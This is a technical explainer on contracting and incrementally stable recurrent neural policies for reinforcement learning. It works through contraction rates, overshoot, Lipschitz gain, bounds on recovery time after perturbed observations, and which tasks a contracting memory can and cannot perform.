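# Contracting and incrementally stable recurrent networks that forget perturbed observations

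## How a recurrent policy keeps a false observation, and what it means to forget it

Contracting and incrementally stable recurrent networks are neural networks whose internal memory provably recovers from false inputs. When a sensor fails for a moment, or an attacker tampers with it, the memory moves away from the value it would otherwise have had and then returns to it, whatever inputs follow. The idea comes from control theory. It matters for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward, because an agent that needs memory can keep a single error in memory for a very long time.

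A *policy* is the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. The simplest policies use only the current observation, which is enough for a sliding-tile puzzle because the board shows everything that matters. Many tasks are *partially observed*, meaning that the same observation can occur in situations that call for different actions, so the agent needs to remember earlier observations. A single camera frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Two junctions in a maze may look identical, and the correct turn depends on how the robot got there. Researchers model such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An agent may also need memory because it does not know at the outset which of many related tasks it faces and has to work this out over several attempts (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent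 Neural Policies*).

A recurrent policy meets the need with a *hidden state*, a vector h that the network updates at every step and carries into the next. With x(t) for the observation at step t and a(t) for the action,

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t)),  a(t) = π(x(t), h(t)).

Training shapes both functions, and no one specifies what h should store. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (Bonassi, Farina and colleagues, 2021) notes that the states of a recurrent network are unobserved and generally have no physical meaning. An operator therefore has no true value to compare the hidden state with, and no obvious way to correct it by hand.

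### From one false observation to many wrong actions

An *observation perturbation* is a bounded change to what the policy observes, caused by noise, a fault or an adversary; ε denotes its size per step. It leaves the true state unchanged, as in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), where the adversary changes only the observation of a state.

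Suppose two copies of the same policy receive the same sequence of observations, except that at step s the second copy receives x(s) + δ, with δ no larger than ε. Their hidden states are equal until then. At step s the second copy may choose a wrong action. It also computes its next hidden state from the false observation, so h′(s+1) = f(h(s), x(s) + δ) differs from h(s+1) = f(h(s), x(s)). At step s+1 both copies receive the correct observation x(s+1), but they can still act differently because π also takes the hidden state as an argument. The difference in hidden states also enters later updates, and the equations so far put no limit on how long the effect of this one-step fault lasts.

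(In use, the wrong actions would also change what the policy observes later. Fixing the observations in advance isolates the part of the problem that belongs to the network.)

One common defence limits how far the action can move at the step where the perturbation arrives. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) describes training penalties that push a policy towards similar decisions for similar observations, and builds such a limit into the architecture of the network itself. For a recurrent policy, a certificate of this kind, meaning a proven numerical bound, would read

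|π(x + δ, h) − π(x, h)| ≤ Lε for every δ no larger than ε.

The bound has the same h on both sides, so it covers the step of the perturbation, when the two copies still share a hidden state. It does not limit |π(x, h′) − π(x, h)|, which matters at every later step.

A recurrent policy can have the best possible per-step certificate and still never forget a false observation. Suppose the hidden state is a running sum, h(t+1) = h(t) + x(t), and the action is a(t) = h(t). The action at step t does not depend on x(t), so the per-step certificate holds with L = 0. Yet an error of size ε in one observation shifts every later action by ε. If the update is instead h(t+1) = 2h(t) + x(t), the certificate still holds with L = 0, but the error doubles at each step.

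Some other guarantees cover more than one step but do not give the number of steps after which a passing fault no longer matters. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) certifies reward under perturbations that occur at every step and may depend on earlier ones. In its formal model, however, the action depends only on the current observation, so there is no hidden state to corrupt. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) covers policies with memory, in the form of finite-state controllers. It computes how far the sensor's behaviour may deviate from the assumed model before the policy is no longer safe to deploy, which is useful against lasting sensor drift.

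### Contraction and the leaky memory

From step s+1 onwards the two copies receive identical inputs and differ only in their hidden states. Forgetting the perturbation therefore means that two different hidden states, fed the same inputs, come together. *Contraction* is this property with a rate attached. A network is contracting if there are numbers K > 0 and λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1 such that, for any two initial hidden states and any input sequence that both copies share,

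|h′(t) − h(t)| ≤ K λᵗ |h′(0) − h(0)| at every step t.

*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) uses this definition, though that paper and several other groups write α for the *contraction rate* λ. The same pair of numbers must hold for every starting point and every input sequence, including inputs that never occurred in training. Time zero is also arbitrary, so it can be set at the first correct observation after a fault.

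The smallest example is the *leaky memory*, a single number that loses a fixed fraction of itself at each step:

h(t+1) = λh(t) + x(t), with 0 ≤ λ < 1.

If two copies of the leaky memory receive the same observations, the observation cancels when we subtract one update from the other, leaving h′(t+1) − h(t+1) = λ(h′(t) − h(t)). After t steps the difference is λᵗ times its initial value, so the leaky memory contracts with rate λ and K = 1. When λ = 1, the memory becomes the running sum from before, which never forgets the initial difference.

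K is the *overshoot*, an allowance for differences that grow before they shrink. This can happen with only two coordinates. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021) uses, for another purpose, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0). If this matrix updates a two-number hidden state, a difference of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0) after one step, then (1, 0), then (0.5, 0), and keeps halving. The rate is 0.5, yet the error first doubles, so the rate does not bound the error without K. The smallest K that covers every starting difference here is about 4.1, although no difference ever grows by more than a factor of about 2.1. K has to be larger than the actual peak because it multiplies a term that has already begun to decay when the peak occurs.

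Contraction also does not limit how large the difference is when it first appears. The update h(t+1) = λh(t) + 1000x(t) contracts at the same rate as the leaky memory, but a false observation initially changes its state a thousand times as much.

### Bounds that also count the inputs

Two further properties compare runs whose inputs differ. *Incremental input-to-state stability* (δISS) bounds the distance between hidden states by one term for their initial distance and another for the difference between their inputs. In the form that Bonassi and colleagues give,

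|h′(t) − h(t)| ≤ β(|h′(0) − h(0)|, t) + ρ(largest |x′(s) − x(s)| so far).

The function β grows with the initial distance and falls to zero as t increases. The function ρ is zero when the inputs agree and rises with the difference between them. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022) explain in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* that in the long run the inputs alone determine the state, whatever the initial conditions.

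The second term of the δISS bound depends on the largest input difference so far, so after one false observation of size ε it stays at ρ(ε), and the bound as written never returns to zero. To show that the network forgets the observation, we can treat the hidden states at the first correct step as new initial states. The inputs agree from then on, so the second term is zero and the first decays to zero. δISS therefore guarantees forgetting, but its definition doesn't set a rate, because β may decay arbitrarily slowly. A claim of δISS supports a recovery time only if β is also given. Contraction comes with an exponential rate, and a contracting network whose update has limited sensitivity to x is also δISS.

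The *Lipschitz bound* γ, also called incremental ℓ2 gain, concerns the output of the network, which for a policy is the action. For two runs from the same initial hidden state it requires

‖a′ − a‖ ≤ γ ‖x′ − x‖,

where the double bars mean the root of the sum of squares over all steps up to any chosen time. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, add a term for runs that start from different states. If the only perturbation is one false observation of size ε, the squared errors in all later actions together cannot exceed γ²ε². The running sum has no finite γ, since its error persists and the total grows without limit. So the Lipschitz bound covers the route through the hidden state that a per-step certificate misses.

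The bound γ limits the total effect of a false observation but does little to limit when that effect occurs. A network that stores each observation and outputs it a thousand steps later has γ = 1. One false observation doesn't change its actions for a thousand steps, then changes them by the full size of the error. Someone building a network therefore has reason to want both properties, since K and λ limit how long the damage lasts.

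### Why stability around a resting point is not enough

Most engineers first learn about stability as a property of an equilibrium, a state at which a system stays if left alone. The equilibrium is stable if nearby states remain nearby, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it. Input-to-state stability (ISS) extends this to disturbances by requiring the state to end up within a distance of the equilibrium that depends on the size of the disturbance. These definitions all compare one run with a fixed point, but analyzing a perturbed policy requires comparing two runs under the same changing input.

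The difference does not matter for linear systems such as the leaky memory. Manchester and colleagues show that the gap between two solutions of a linear system obeys the same equation as a single solution without input, so if one shrinks, so does the other. The difference does matter for nonlinear networks. A standard recurrent network with sigmoid activations keeps every hidden state within fixed limits, but two neighbouring states can still separate rapidly and behave chaotically within them.

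A recurrent network can keep a false observation without being chaotic. For example, the single neuron h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t)) works as a latch. With zero input, it has stable resting points near +0.96 and −0.96. If it starts at +0.96 and receives one false observation of −1, the state drops to about 0.72 and then climbs back. If the false observation is −3 instead, the state falls to about −0.80, settles near −0.96, and stays there however many correct zeros follow. Both resting points are stable in the ordinary sense, but the neuron is not contracting, because two hidden states fed the same inputs can remain about 1.9 apart forever.

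Li and colleagues trained recurrent policies on mazes and simple video games, made a tiny change to one of two otherwise identical runs, and measured the average rate at which the runs separated over 1,000 steps. The rate was negative for trained policies, meaning the runs came together, and positive for randomly initialized networks. This held for two quite different recurrent designs and two training methods, which suggests that training often produces some forgetting even in unconstrained networks. But the measurement covers the policy and its environment together, after the policy has settled into a routine, and only for very small changes. The latch would pass a test of that kind at either resting point. A negative rate for tiny changes therefore does not rule out the case that worries safety engineers, in which a larger false observation pushes the hidden state into a different routine.

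Barbara and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering controller design. A learned controller has to work in a wide range of conditions, including some absent from its training data, so stability around one known equilibrium is not enough. They argue for incremental notions of stability, such as contraction, which apply to every trajectory.

### Origins

The mathematics of contraction predates neural networks, and Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, trace it to Stefan Banach's work on maps that bring points closer together, and then to stability results by Demidovich and Krasovskii. The usual modern reference is a 1998 paper by Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine, who studied the distance between infinitesimally close trajectories. Their method allows the measure of distance to vary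 from place to place, so a system can contract in a suitable metric even where ordinary distance temporarily grows. In 2002 David Angeli brought the stability of trajectories relative to one another into the framework of input-to-state stability, which is where δISS comes from. Control theorists also speak of "convergent" systems. Any two solutions approach each other in both convergent and incrementally stable systems, but *convergent vs incremental stability* (2012) gives two examples to show that neither property implies the other.

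In an echo state network, which Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2001, the recurrent weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer, by least squares. The network relies on the *echo state property*, which is closely related to contraction: after long enough, the hidden state depends only on the input history, not on the initial state. The property does not specify how fast the network forgets its initial state. The recurrent equilibrium networks of Revay and colleagues, a later family that contracts by construction, include previously known sets of contracting recurrent networks and echo state networks as special cases.

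*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists ISS and δISS among the guarantees available when a recurrent network models the system under control. But for policies trained by model-free reinforcement learning, where the agent learns by trial and error without such a model, it lists the closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic".

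## Calculating how long a perturbation lasts

The contraction bound applies only while both copies of the network receive the same inputs. A perturbed policy may receive a different input at every step for some time, so the calculation needs one more number. Let L be the most by which a single update can magnify a change in its input:

|f(h, x + δ) − f(h, x)| ≤ L|δ| for every h, x and δ.

L here describes the update f, whereas in the previous section's per-step certificate it described the action. For a simple recurrent layer, tanh(Wh + Ux + b), L is at most the largest singular value of U (the most U can stretch a vector), because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. If an image encoder feeds the layer, the encoder's sensitivity multiplies L. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a quick upper limit, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this product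 is typically far too pessimistic.

### Changing one observation at a time

Suppose the policy observes x(s) + δ(s) instead of x(s) at every step s before t. We can compare its hidden state with the correct one through a series of intermediate runs. Run k receives perturbed observations at the first k steps and correct ones afterwards, so run 0 has no perturbations and run t is the fully perturbed run.

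Runs s and s+1 differ only in the input at step s. Their hidden states are equal until that step's update, which separates them by at most L|δ(s)|. From step s+1 onwards both runs receive the same correct observations, so by contraction their states are at most K λᵗ⁻ˢ⁻¹ L|δ(s)| apart at step t. *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) has a bound of the same form for the influence of one input on a later state.

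The distance between the two ends of the chain cannot exceed the sum of the distances between neighbours, so

|h′(t) − h(t)| ≤ K L ( |δ(t−1)| + λ|δ(t−2)| + λ²|δ(t−3)| + … + λᵗ⁻¹|δ(0)| ).

Each past perturbation counts with a weight that shrinks by λ per step. If none is larger than ε, the geometric series gives

|h′(t) − h(t)| ≤ K L ε (1 − λᵗ)/(1 − λ) ≤ K L ε/(1 − λ).

The right-hand side is an upper bound that holds however long the perturbation lasts. The tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) proves the same bound for a general disturbance added to the state at each step, where the size of the largest disturbance replaces Lε.

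The chain applies the factor K only once for each false observation, which matters when K is above 1. A more obvious derivation would apply the contraction bound afresh at every step, multiplying the error by K each time. With K = 2 and λ = 0.9, that bound would grow by a factor of 1.8 per step and soon be useless.

The size of δ here is its Euclidean length, while many robustness claims use an ε that limits the error in each sensor or pixel. An error of up to 0.1 in each of d components can have length 0.1√d. For an 84-by-84 image that is 8.4, so the ceiling is 84 times what it would be for a length of 0.1.

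### The leaky memory in numbers

The leaky memory h(t+1) = λh(t) + x(t) has K = L = 1. If ε = 0.1 and the action equals the hidden state, the upper bound is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0 for λ = 0.9. For λ = 0.99 it is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, a hundred times the error in any single observation.

When correct observations resume, every term in the sum gains another factor λ at each step, so after n clean steps the whole bound is λⁿ times what it was. If D is the bound at the first clean step and e is the tolerance, the deviation is within tolerance after

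n ≥ ln(D/e) / ln(1/λ)

steps. The deviation in the leaky memory behaves as follows when every error is +0.1:

| Length of the perturbation | Deviation when it ends, λ = 0.9 | Clean steps until below 0.01 | Deviation when it ends, λ = 0.99 | Clean steps until below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.1 | 22 | 0.1 | 230 |
| 10 steps | 0.65 | 40 | 0.96 | 454 |
| Long enough to reach the ceiling | 1.0 | 44 | 10 | 688 |

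Moving λ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the longest recovery by almost 16, from 44 steps to 688. Most of the increase comes from the slower decay, which alone would raise the recovery to 459 steps. The other 229 steps are the time the slower memory takes to fall from 10 to 1. A builder can't simply choose the smallest λ, because λ also determines how quickly correct observations are erased.

These figures are exact for a constant bias, such as a miscalibrated sensor. Random noise causes a much smaller deviation because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. If each error is independently +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the root-mean-square deviation with λ = 0.99 settles at about 0.71 instead of 10. An adversary who knows the network can choose signs that make the errors add up, so the ceiling is the right estimate for an attack.

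### Defining recovery time

Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, give recovery time a formal definition. Suppose the two runs receive the same observations from step t₀ onwards. For a tolerance e, the recovery time is the smallest n ≥ 0 such that

|a′(t) − a(t)| ≤ e for every t ≥ t₀ + n,

and it is infinite if no such n exists. The words "for every" exclude a deviation that dips below the tolerance and comes back, as can happen when K is large or when the network stores an error and outputs it later.

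The tolerance has to be above zero because an exponentially shrinking difference never reaches zero. Some control theory requires the difference to reach exactly zero within a finite number of steps, but Yoshihara and colleagues point out that this puts strict constraints on the model and that nobody had established it for conventional recurrent networks. They argue that a tolerance is enough in practice, given rounding errors.

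The recovery time defined this way depends on the observations and on the initial hidden state. A guarantee needs an upper bound that holds for all of them, and the formula with D provides one. But the formula also requires a value for ε, which is hard to choose for a broken sensor that may report anything. If the hidden state always stays within a bounded set, the diameter of that set can replace the deviation at the first clean step. For example, two hidden states of 64 tanh units can never be more than 16 apart, so with K = 1 and λ = 0.9 the deviation caused by any fault falls below 0.01 within 71 clean steps. (If K is above 1, it multiplies the 16.) Yoshihara and colleagues use the same method to bound the recovery time of an LSTM, a widely used gated recurrent network, from its weights alone.

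### Where K comes from

Few networks shrink the ordinary distance between hidden states at every step. Proofs of contraction therefore usually measure distance with a positive definite matrix P, which weights some directions of the hidden state more heavily than others:

|Δ|_P = √(ΔᵀPΔ), where Δ = h′ − h.

Suppose this distance shrinks by λ at every step, without exception. To return to ordinary distance we need the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P, since √p_min |Δ| ≤ |Δ|_P ≤ √p_max |Δ|. One conversion at the start and one at the end give

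|Δ(t)| ≤ √(p_max/p_min) λᵗ |Δ(0)|.

So K is the square root of p_max/p_min, the condition number of P. It records how unevenly P weights the different directions.

A reader of these proofs should check whether the rate applies to the distance or to its square. Revay and colleagues define α as the contraction rate of the distance, but in their proof α multiplies the squared distance ΔᵀPΔ, so the distance shrinks only by a factor of √α per step. If a claimed rate of 0.9 applies to the squared distance, λ is about 0.95, and the recovery time for the leaky memory at its ceiling would be 101 steps instead of 44.

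K multiplies the ceiling and adds ln K/ln(1/λ) steps to the bound on recovery time. With K = 10, this adds about 22 steps at λ = 0.9 and about 230 at λ = 0.99. Some of this increase may reflect real behaviour, since stable linear systems can deviate considerably before they settle. In *Upper Bounds on Peaks in Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, Ahiyevich, Parsegov and Shcherbakov (2018) bound the peaks of these deviations with matrix inequalities and design feedback that keeps them small.

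But K may also be large only because of the proof method. For the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) from the previous section, the best possible P at rate 0.5 gives K ≈ 8.1, about twice the smallest valid K. If L = 1 and perturbations can push the state in any direction, this K gives an upper bound of 16.2ε on the deviation, while the largest deviation that can occur is 5.1ε.

The builder can tighten such a bound in two ways without changing the network. The first is to use a slower rate. For the same matrix, λ = 0.6 allows a more even P with K ≈ 4.4, which lowers the ceiling to 10.9ε. The faster rate still gives the better bound from the third clean step onwards, but both bounds are valid, so the builder can use the smaller one at each step. The second way is to measure the perturbation in the P distance too, and convert to ordinary distance only at the end. A large K then loosens the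 bound little if the observations never push the state in the directions that P weights heavily. For example, if observations enter only the first coordinate of the example network, the ceiling is 2.8ε at rate 0.5, close to the true value of 2ε.

### What a Lipschitz bound leaves open

*R2DN*, a 2025 paper by Barbara, Wang and Manchester on a faster relative of the recurrent equilibrium network, defines contraction, with its rate and overshoot, separately from the Lipschitz bound γ. People who quote robustness figures often give only γ, which doesn't determine when the action errors occur, as the earlier example of the thousand-step delay showed.

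The gap widens when perturbations continue, because the deviation permitted by the gain bound grows with the number of steps T, while the ceiling from contraction doesn't depend on T. If every observation is off by ε for T steps, the root sum of squares of the input errors is ε√T, so the root sum of squares of the output errors can be as large as γε√T. The definition allows all of that output error to fall on one step. With γ = 1, ε = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the bound permits a deviation of 10 in a single action.

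The leaky memory with λ = 0.9 has a γ of 10. After 10,000 perturbed steps, the Lipschitz bound therefore allows a deviation of 100 in one action, although the true maximum is 1.0.

Control engineers call the two quantities RMS gain and peak gain. For a linear system in discrete time, they are determined by different norms (Pearson and Boyd, 1987, *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers*). *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* (1987) notes that a system can respond weakly at every frequency and still greatly amplify the peaks of a signal. It also proves that the peak gain of a linear system with n state variables is at most 2n + 1 times its RMS gain. A linear policy with 50 state variables and γ = 1 can therefore never deviate by more than 10.1 when ε = 0.1, however large T is. *Minimizing transients via the Kreiss system norm* (2023) gives a version for several inputs and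 outputs, in which the limit also grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Both results are for linear systems, so they don't turn a bound on γ into a bound on the deviation of a nonlinear network.

Contraction gives a Lipschitz bound if L is finite and the action changes by at most c_h times a change in the hidden state plus c_x times a change in the observation. Then γ is at most c_x + c_h K L/(1−λ), and the peak gain has the same upper bound. Revay and colleagues prove that every contracting network in their family has a finite γ, but the proof shows only that some sufficiently large value works. A small γ doesn't imply contraction, because a network can keep an error forever in a part of the hidden state that never affects the action.

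Other methods compute these gains directly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) unrolls a network over a fixed number of steps and bounds its Lipschitz constant by convex optimization. The bound was about 1% above the largest sensitivity that a search could find on short sequences, and about 30% above it on longer ones. That margin is good, but the bound covers only a fixed length, and a policy may run for longer. *Incremental Peak-to-Peak Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-Time Positive Lur'e Systems* (2025) uses linear programming to compute peak gain. Lur'e systems are linear systems in feedback with a memoryless nonlinearity. Recurrent equilibrium networks have the same structure, but the method needs a positivity condition that a trained policy will not usually meet.

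### From the hidden state to the action

For a continuous action, such as a steering angle, the conversion takes one line. While the perturbation lasts,

|a′ − a| ≤ c_x ε + c_h K L ε/(1−λ),

where the direct effect of the current false observation comes first and the effect of the remembered ones second. The direct effect disappears at the first correct observation, and the other shrinks by λ per step. To find the recovery time, set D = c_h K L ε/(1−λ) and state e in the units of the action. An engineer who can accept half a degree of steering error has a tolerance to put into the formula.

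A discrete action, such as left or right, doesn't change gradually. The policy computes a score for each option and takes the highest, so what decides is the *margin*, the gap between the best two scores. If no score moves by as much as half the margin, the choice cannot change. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* proves this for a policy without memory whose scores never change by more than the largest change in any component of the observation. Brau and colleagues state the general rule, in which the margin is divided by the Lipschitz constant of the scores and by a factor that depends on how one measures distance, √2 for Euclidean length. Applied to the hidden state, it guarantees the correct run's action at a clean step whenever

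|h′ − h| < margin/(√2 c_h),

where c_h is now the Lipschitz constant of the scores with respect to h.

For the leaky memory with λ = 0.99 at its ceiling of 10, and c_h = 1, a decision with a margin of 1.0 is safe after 264 clean steps, and one with a margin of 0.1 only after 493. The perturbed policy may match the unperturbed one for hundreds of steps and then differ at a close decision. Unless the margin has a known lower limit, a discrete policy has no guaranteed recovery time, and at an exact tie any remaining deviation can change the choice. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the unperturbed run, which may itself have chosen badly.

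Training can widen the margins. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) adds a loss that increases the gap between the best and second-best Q-values, the policy's estimates of the future reward from each action. But the recovery time depends on the margin relative to c_h. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and c_h by ten, so the recovery time stays the same. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* prevents this rescaling by using an architecture that fixes the Lipschitz constant of the scores at 1 before it trains for margin.

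These calculations assume that the later observations are the same in both runs. A policy's actions can violate this assumption. A robot that takes a wrong turn sees a different corridor, and the difference between the two corridors enters the sum as a new δ. The inequality still holds if δ(s) includes such differences, but ε no longer bounds them, and neither K nor λ determines when they end.

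## Deciding whether the task allows forgetting

The bounds on recovery time hold for any difference between two observations, regardless of which one is correct. A contracting network therefore forgets correct observations at least as fast as its guarantee requires it to forget incorrect ones. Some tasks require the network to remember observations for longer than this allows, and a builder can identify those tasks before training a network.

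### Why one bit cannot last

Suppose a policy observes a cue of +1 or −1 at step 0 and must later output the same number, and suppose every observation after the cue is identical in the two cases. Both runs start from the same hidden state, so the first update separates them by at most 2L, with L as in the previous section. From then on the runs share all their inputs, and after t more updates their hidden states are at most 2KLλᵗ apart. If the action changes by at most c_h times a change in the hidden state, then

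|a₊ − a₋| ≤ 2 c_h K L λᵗ.

The correct actions differ by 2, so the policy can be right in both cases only while

t ≤ ln(c_h K L) / ln(1/λ).

The right-hand side is finite for any weights, so no contracting network can hold a bit indefinitely. Raising c_h, K or L extends the limit, but it also raises the bound on the effect of a single false observation of size ε, which is c_h K L λᵗ ε after t updates. If the policy still answers correctly when the cue is t updates old, c_h K L λᵗ is at least 1, so the bound can't show that the perturbation has shrunk below ε. For example, a leaky memory that retains half of a cue after T steps needs about 6.6T steps to reduce any perturbation to 1% of its original size.

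Paaßen, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers*, proved a version that requires only a continuous readout, with no limit c_h on its slope. Their task is to recognize sequences made of one *a* followed only by *b*'s. If the input *b* repeats, a contracting network approaches a single resting state, by Banach's theorem, whether the first symbol was *a* or *b*. A continuous readout then gives nearly equal outputs for two sequences that it should label 1 and 0. Their proof assumes K = 1, but the argument also works for larger K if we take n updates at a time, with n large enough that Kλⁿ < 1.

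A policy with discrete actions isn't continuous, so in theory the theorem need not apply to it. In the leaky memory, the stored cue keeps its sign as long as all later inputs are zero, so an action that depends only on the sign of h stays correct indefinitely. But with λ = 0.99 the margin shrinks by 1% per step, so eventually a tiny perturbation is enough to reverse the answer.

The proof excludes every task in which an early observation must affect the action for an unlimited time:

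- A latch is the plainest case, for example an alarm that must stay on after one trigger.
- A counter fails because a robot that has collected four keys and one that has collected five may then walk through identical empty corridors.
- Parity, meaning whether the number of button presses so far is odd or even, fails because one early press reverses every later answer.

The running maximum is another such task. Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, use it as their example of a memory that doesn't fade. The running maximum never magnifies an error, because if two input sequences differ by at most ε, so do their maxima. But a single false reading higher than all the true ones stays in the output permanently.

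These limits come from contraction rather than from recurrence itself. *Efficient encodings of finite automata in discrete-time recurrent neural networks* (Carrasco, Oncina and Forcada) discusses ways to build recurrent networks that behave as finite-state machines on strings of any length. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) shows that LSTMs and recurrent networks with ReLU units can easily count, even at finite precision.

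The proof also depends on the later observations being identical. A robot that turns towards the correct door as soon as it sees the cue doesn't need to remember the cue, because its later camera views differ between the two cases.

### The last k observations are enough

If the policy needs a cue only for a limited time, the builder has to work out how far back a contracting network can see. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, compare a contracting network with a truncated copy, which starts from a zero hidden state k steps ago and receives only the inputs since then. Let B be the largest possible size of an observation and e the tolerance. Their lemma, for K = 1, states that the two hidden states differ by at most e whenever

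k ≥ ln( L B / ((1 − λ) e) ) / ln(1/λ).

The sum over past perturbations from the previous section gives a short proof, which also covers larger K. Assume that a zero hidden state with zero input stays at zero. The truncated copy is then the same as a full run whose inputs were all zero until k steps ago. The two runs differ by at most B in each older input, and the effects of those differences add up to at most

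K L B (λᵏ + λᵏ⁺¹ + …) = K L B λᵏ/(1 − λ).

Setting this equal to e and solving for k gives the formula, with an extra factor K inside the logarithm.

With L = B = 1 and e = 0.01, the window is 66 steps for λ = 0.9 and 917 for λ = 0.99. Because k grows only with the logarithm of 1/e, a tolerance ten times smaller adds 22 steps in the first case and 229 in the second. So a policy without recurrence that receives the last k observations can match any contracting policy to within a small error, and it forgets each observation completely after k steps. That simpler policy is worth trying first when there are only a few sensors and contraction is fast. A stack of 917 camera frames is rarely practical, so a recurrent network can save a lot of memory and computation in that case.

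Miller and Hardt extend the equivalence to training by showing that gradient descent on the full and truncated networks leads to nearly the same weights if k grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The theorem requires step sizes that shrink as 1/t, and the paper gives examples of contracting networks that violate its bound when the steps shrink more slowly. The equivalence also helps interpret benchmark results. If a constrained network does as well as an unconstrained one, as it did on several of their sequence tasks, then either the task doesn't require long memory or the unconstrained network also lacks it.

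### Every fading memory is within reach

Contracting networks can approximate anything that a finite window can compute. The oldest theorem behind this, by Boyd and Chua, applies to systems with *fading memory*. A system has fading memory if, for some sequence of weights that falls to zero with age, two input histories give nearly the same present output whenever all their weighted differences are small. Boyd and Chua prove that if such a system's rule doesn't change over time and its inputs are bounded, a polynomial in the last M inputs can approximate it to any tolerance at all times, not only over a finite interval. They leave open how large M must be in practice.

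Barbara and colleagues mention as a known result that recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) can approximate every contracting and Lipschitz system. The theorem comes from Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, rather than from the original REN paper. For any such system, any limit on input size and any tolerance e, there is a REN whose output stays within e of the system's output at every step.

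The proof first shows that contraction and a Lipschitz bound together make the influence of old inputs decay geometrically, so the system has fading memory. It then uses Boyd and Chua's theorem to replace the system with a function of a finite window of recent inputs. A REN can contain a *delay line*, a row of memory slots that passes each observation one slot further at every step, followed by a memoryless network that reads the slots. The proof establishes only that a suitable REN exists. It doesn't limit the REN's size, its overshoot K or its Lipschitz bound γ, and it doesn't imply that training will find the right weights.

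Research on reservoirs, the fixed recurrent part of an echo state network, reached a similar result. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018), in *Echo state networks are universal*, prove that these networks can approximate any fading-memory system with bounded inputs. They also show that for bounded inputs the choice of weights in the definition doesn't matter, so fading memory carries no information about the rate of forgetting. Consider the output

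a(t) = x(t−1) + x(t−2)/4 + x(t−3)/9 + …,

in which an observation from j steps ago has weight 1/j². This system has fading memory, but no contracting network with a finite Lipschitz constant can reproduce it exactly, since 1/j² falls more slowly than any exponential. If no observation exceeds 1, however, ignoring everything older than 100 steps changes the output by less than 0.01.

The 2018 theorem left open whether the approximating networks themselves forget. *Fading memory echo state networks are universal* (Gonon and Ortega, 2020) showed that they can be chosen to forget. The construction is again a delay line, in which each small group of neurons passes a slightly imperfect copy of each observation to the next group. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (Hammer and Tiño, 2003) had already proved that an automaton whose output depends only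 on the last k symbols can approximate any contracting network on sequences of any length, and that a contracting network can simulate any such automaton. Networks initialized with small weights are contracting when training starts.

If the last k observations determine the correct action, contraction doesn't rule out a good policy, though the network may need a much larger hidden state.

### A cue remembered for 200 steps

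Suppose the policy observes a cue of +1 or −1 at step 0 and must report it at step 200. The true observations at steps 1 to 200 are zero, and every observation, including the cue, may be off by up to 0.1. For the leaky memory, let the action be the updated value λh(t) + x(t), which includes the current observation.

| Memory | Size of the cue at step 200 | Largest error from the 200 later perturbations |
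|---|---|---|
| Leaky, λ = 0.99 | 0.134 | 8.7 |
| Leaky, λ = 0.999 | 0.819 | 18.1 |
| Running sum, λ = 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Delay line with 200 slots | 1 | 0 |

No λ up to 1 makes the leaky memory reliable against an adversary, since the perturbations can always outweigh the cue by a factor of at least 20. Random errors do less harm, but if each is independently +0.1 or −0.1, the sign of the memory is still correct only about 58% of the time with λ = 0.99 and 74% with λ = 0.999, compared with 50% for guessing. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) covers a related linear memory that stores a continuous stream of items. That memory's signal-to-noise ratio also falls exponentially with an item's age, and its capacity is highest at an intermediate λ.

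The delay line returns the observation from 200 steps ago, so its only error is the perturbation of the cue, at most 0.1. It is also contracting, because 200 shared inputs completely replace the initial hidden state. It needs 200 state dimensions for each component of the observation. If the cue's age isn't known in advance, a memoryless network can search the slots for the one value near +1 or −1.

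The finite-window network's contraction constants look much worse than its behaviour. A difference in the first slot keeps its full size for 199 updates and then disappears, so for any chosen rate λ the smallest valid K is λ⁻¹⁹⁹. That is 7.4 for λ = 0.99 and about 1.3 billion for λ = 0.9. Even with the best choice, λ = 0.995, the general upper bound K L ε/(1−λ) on the hidden-state deviation is 54, while the largest possible deviation is 1.4. It is better to bound a finite window's output directly, because someone judging by K and λ alone would reject a design whose output is never wrong by more than 0.1.

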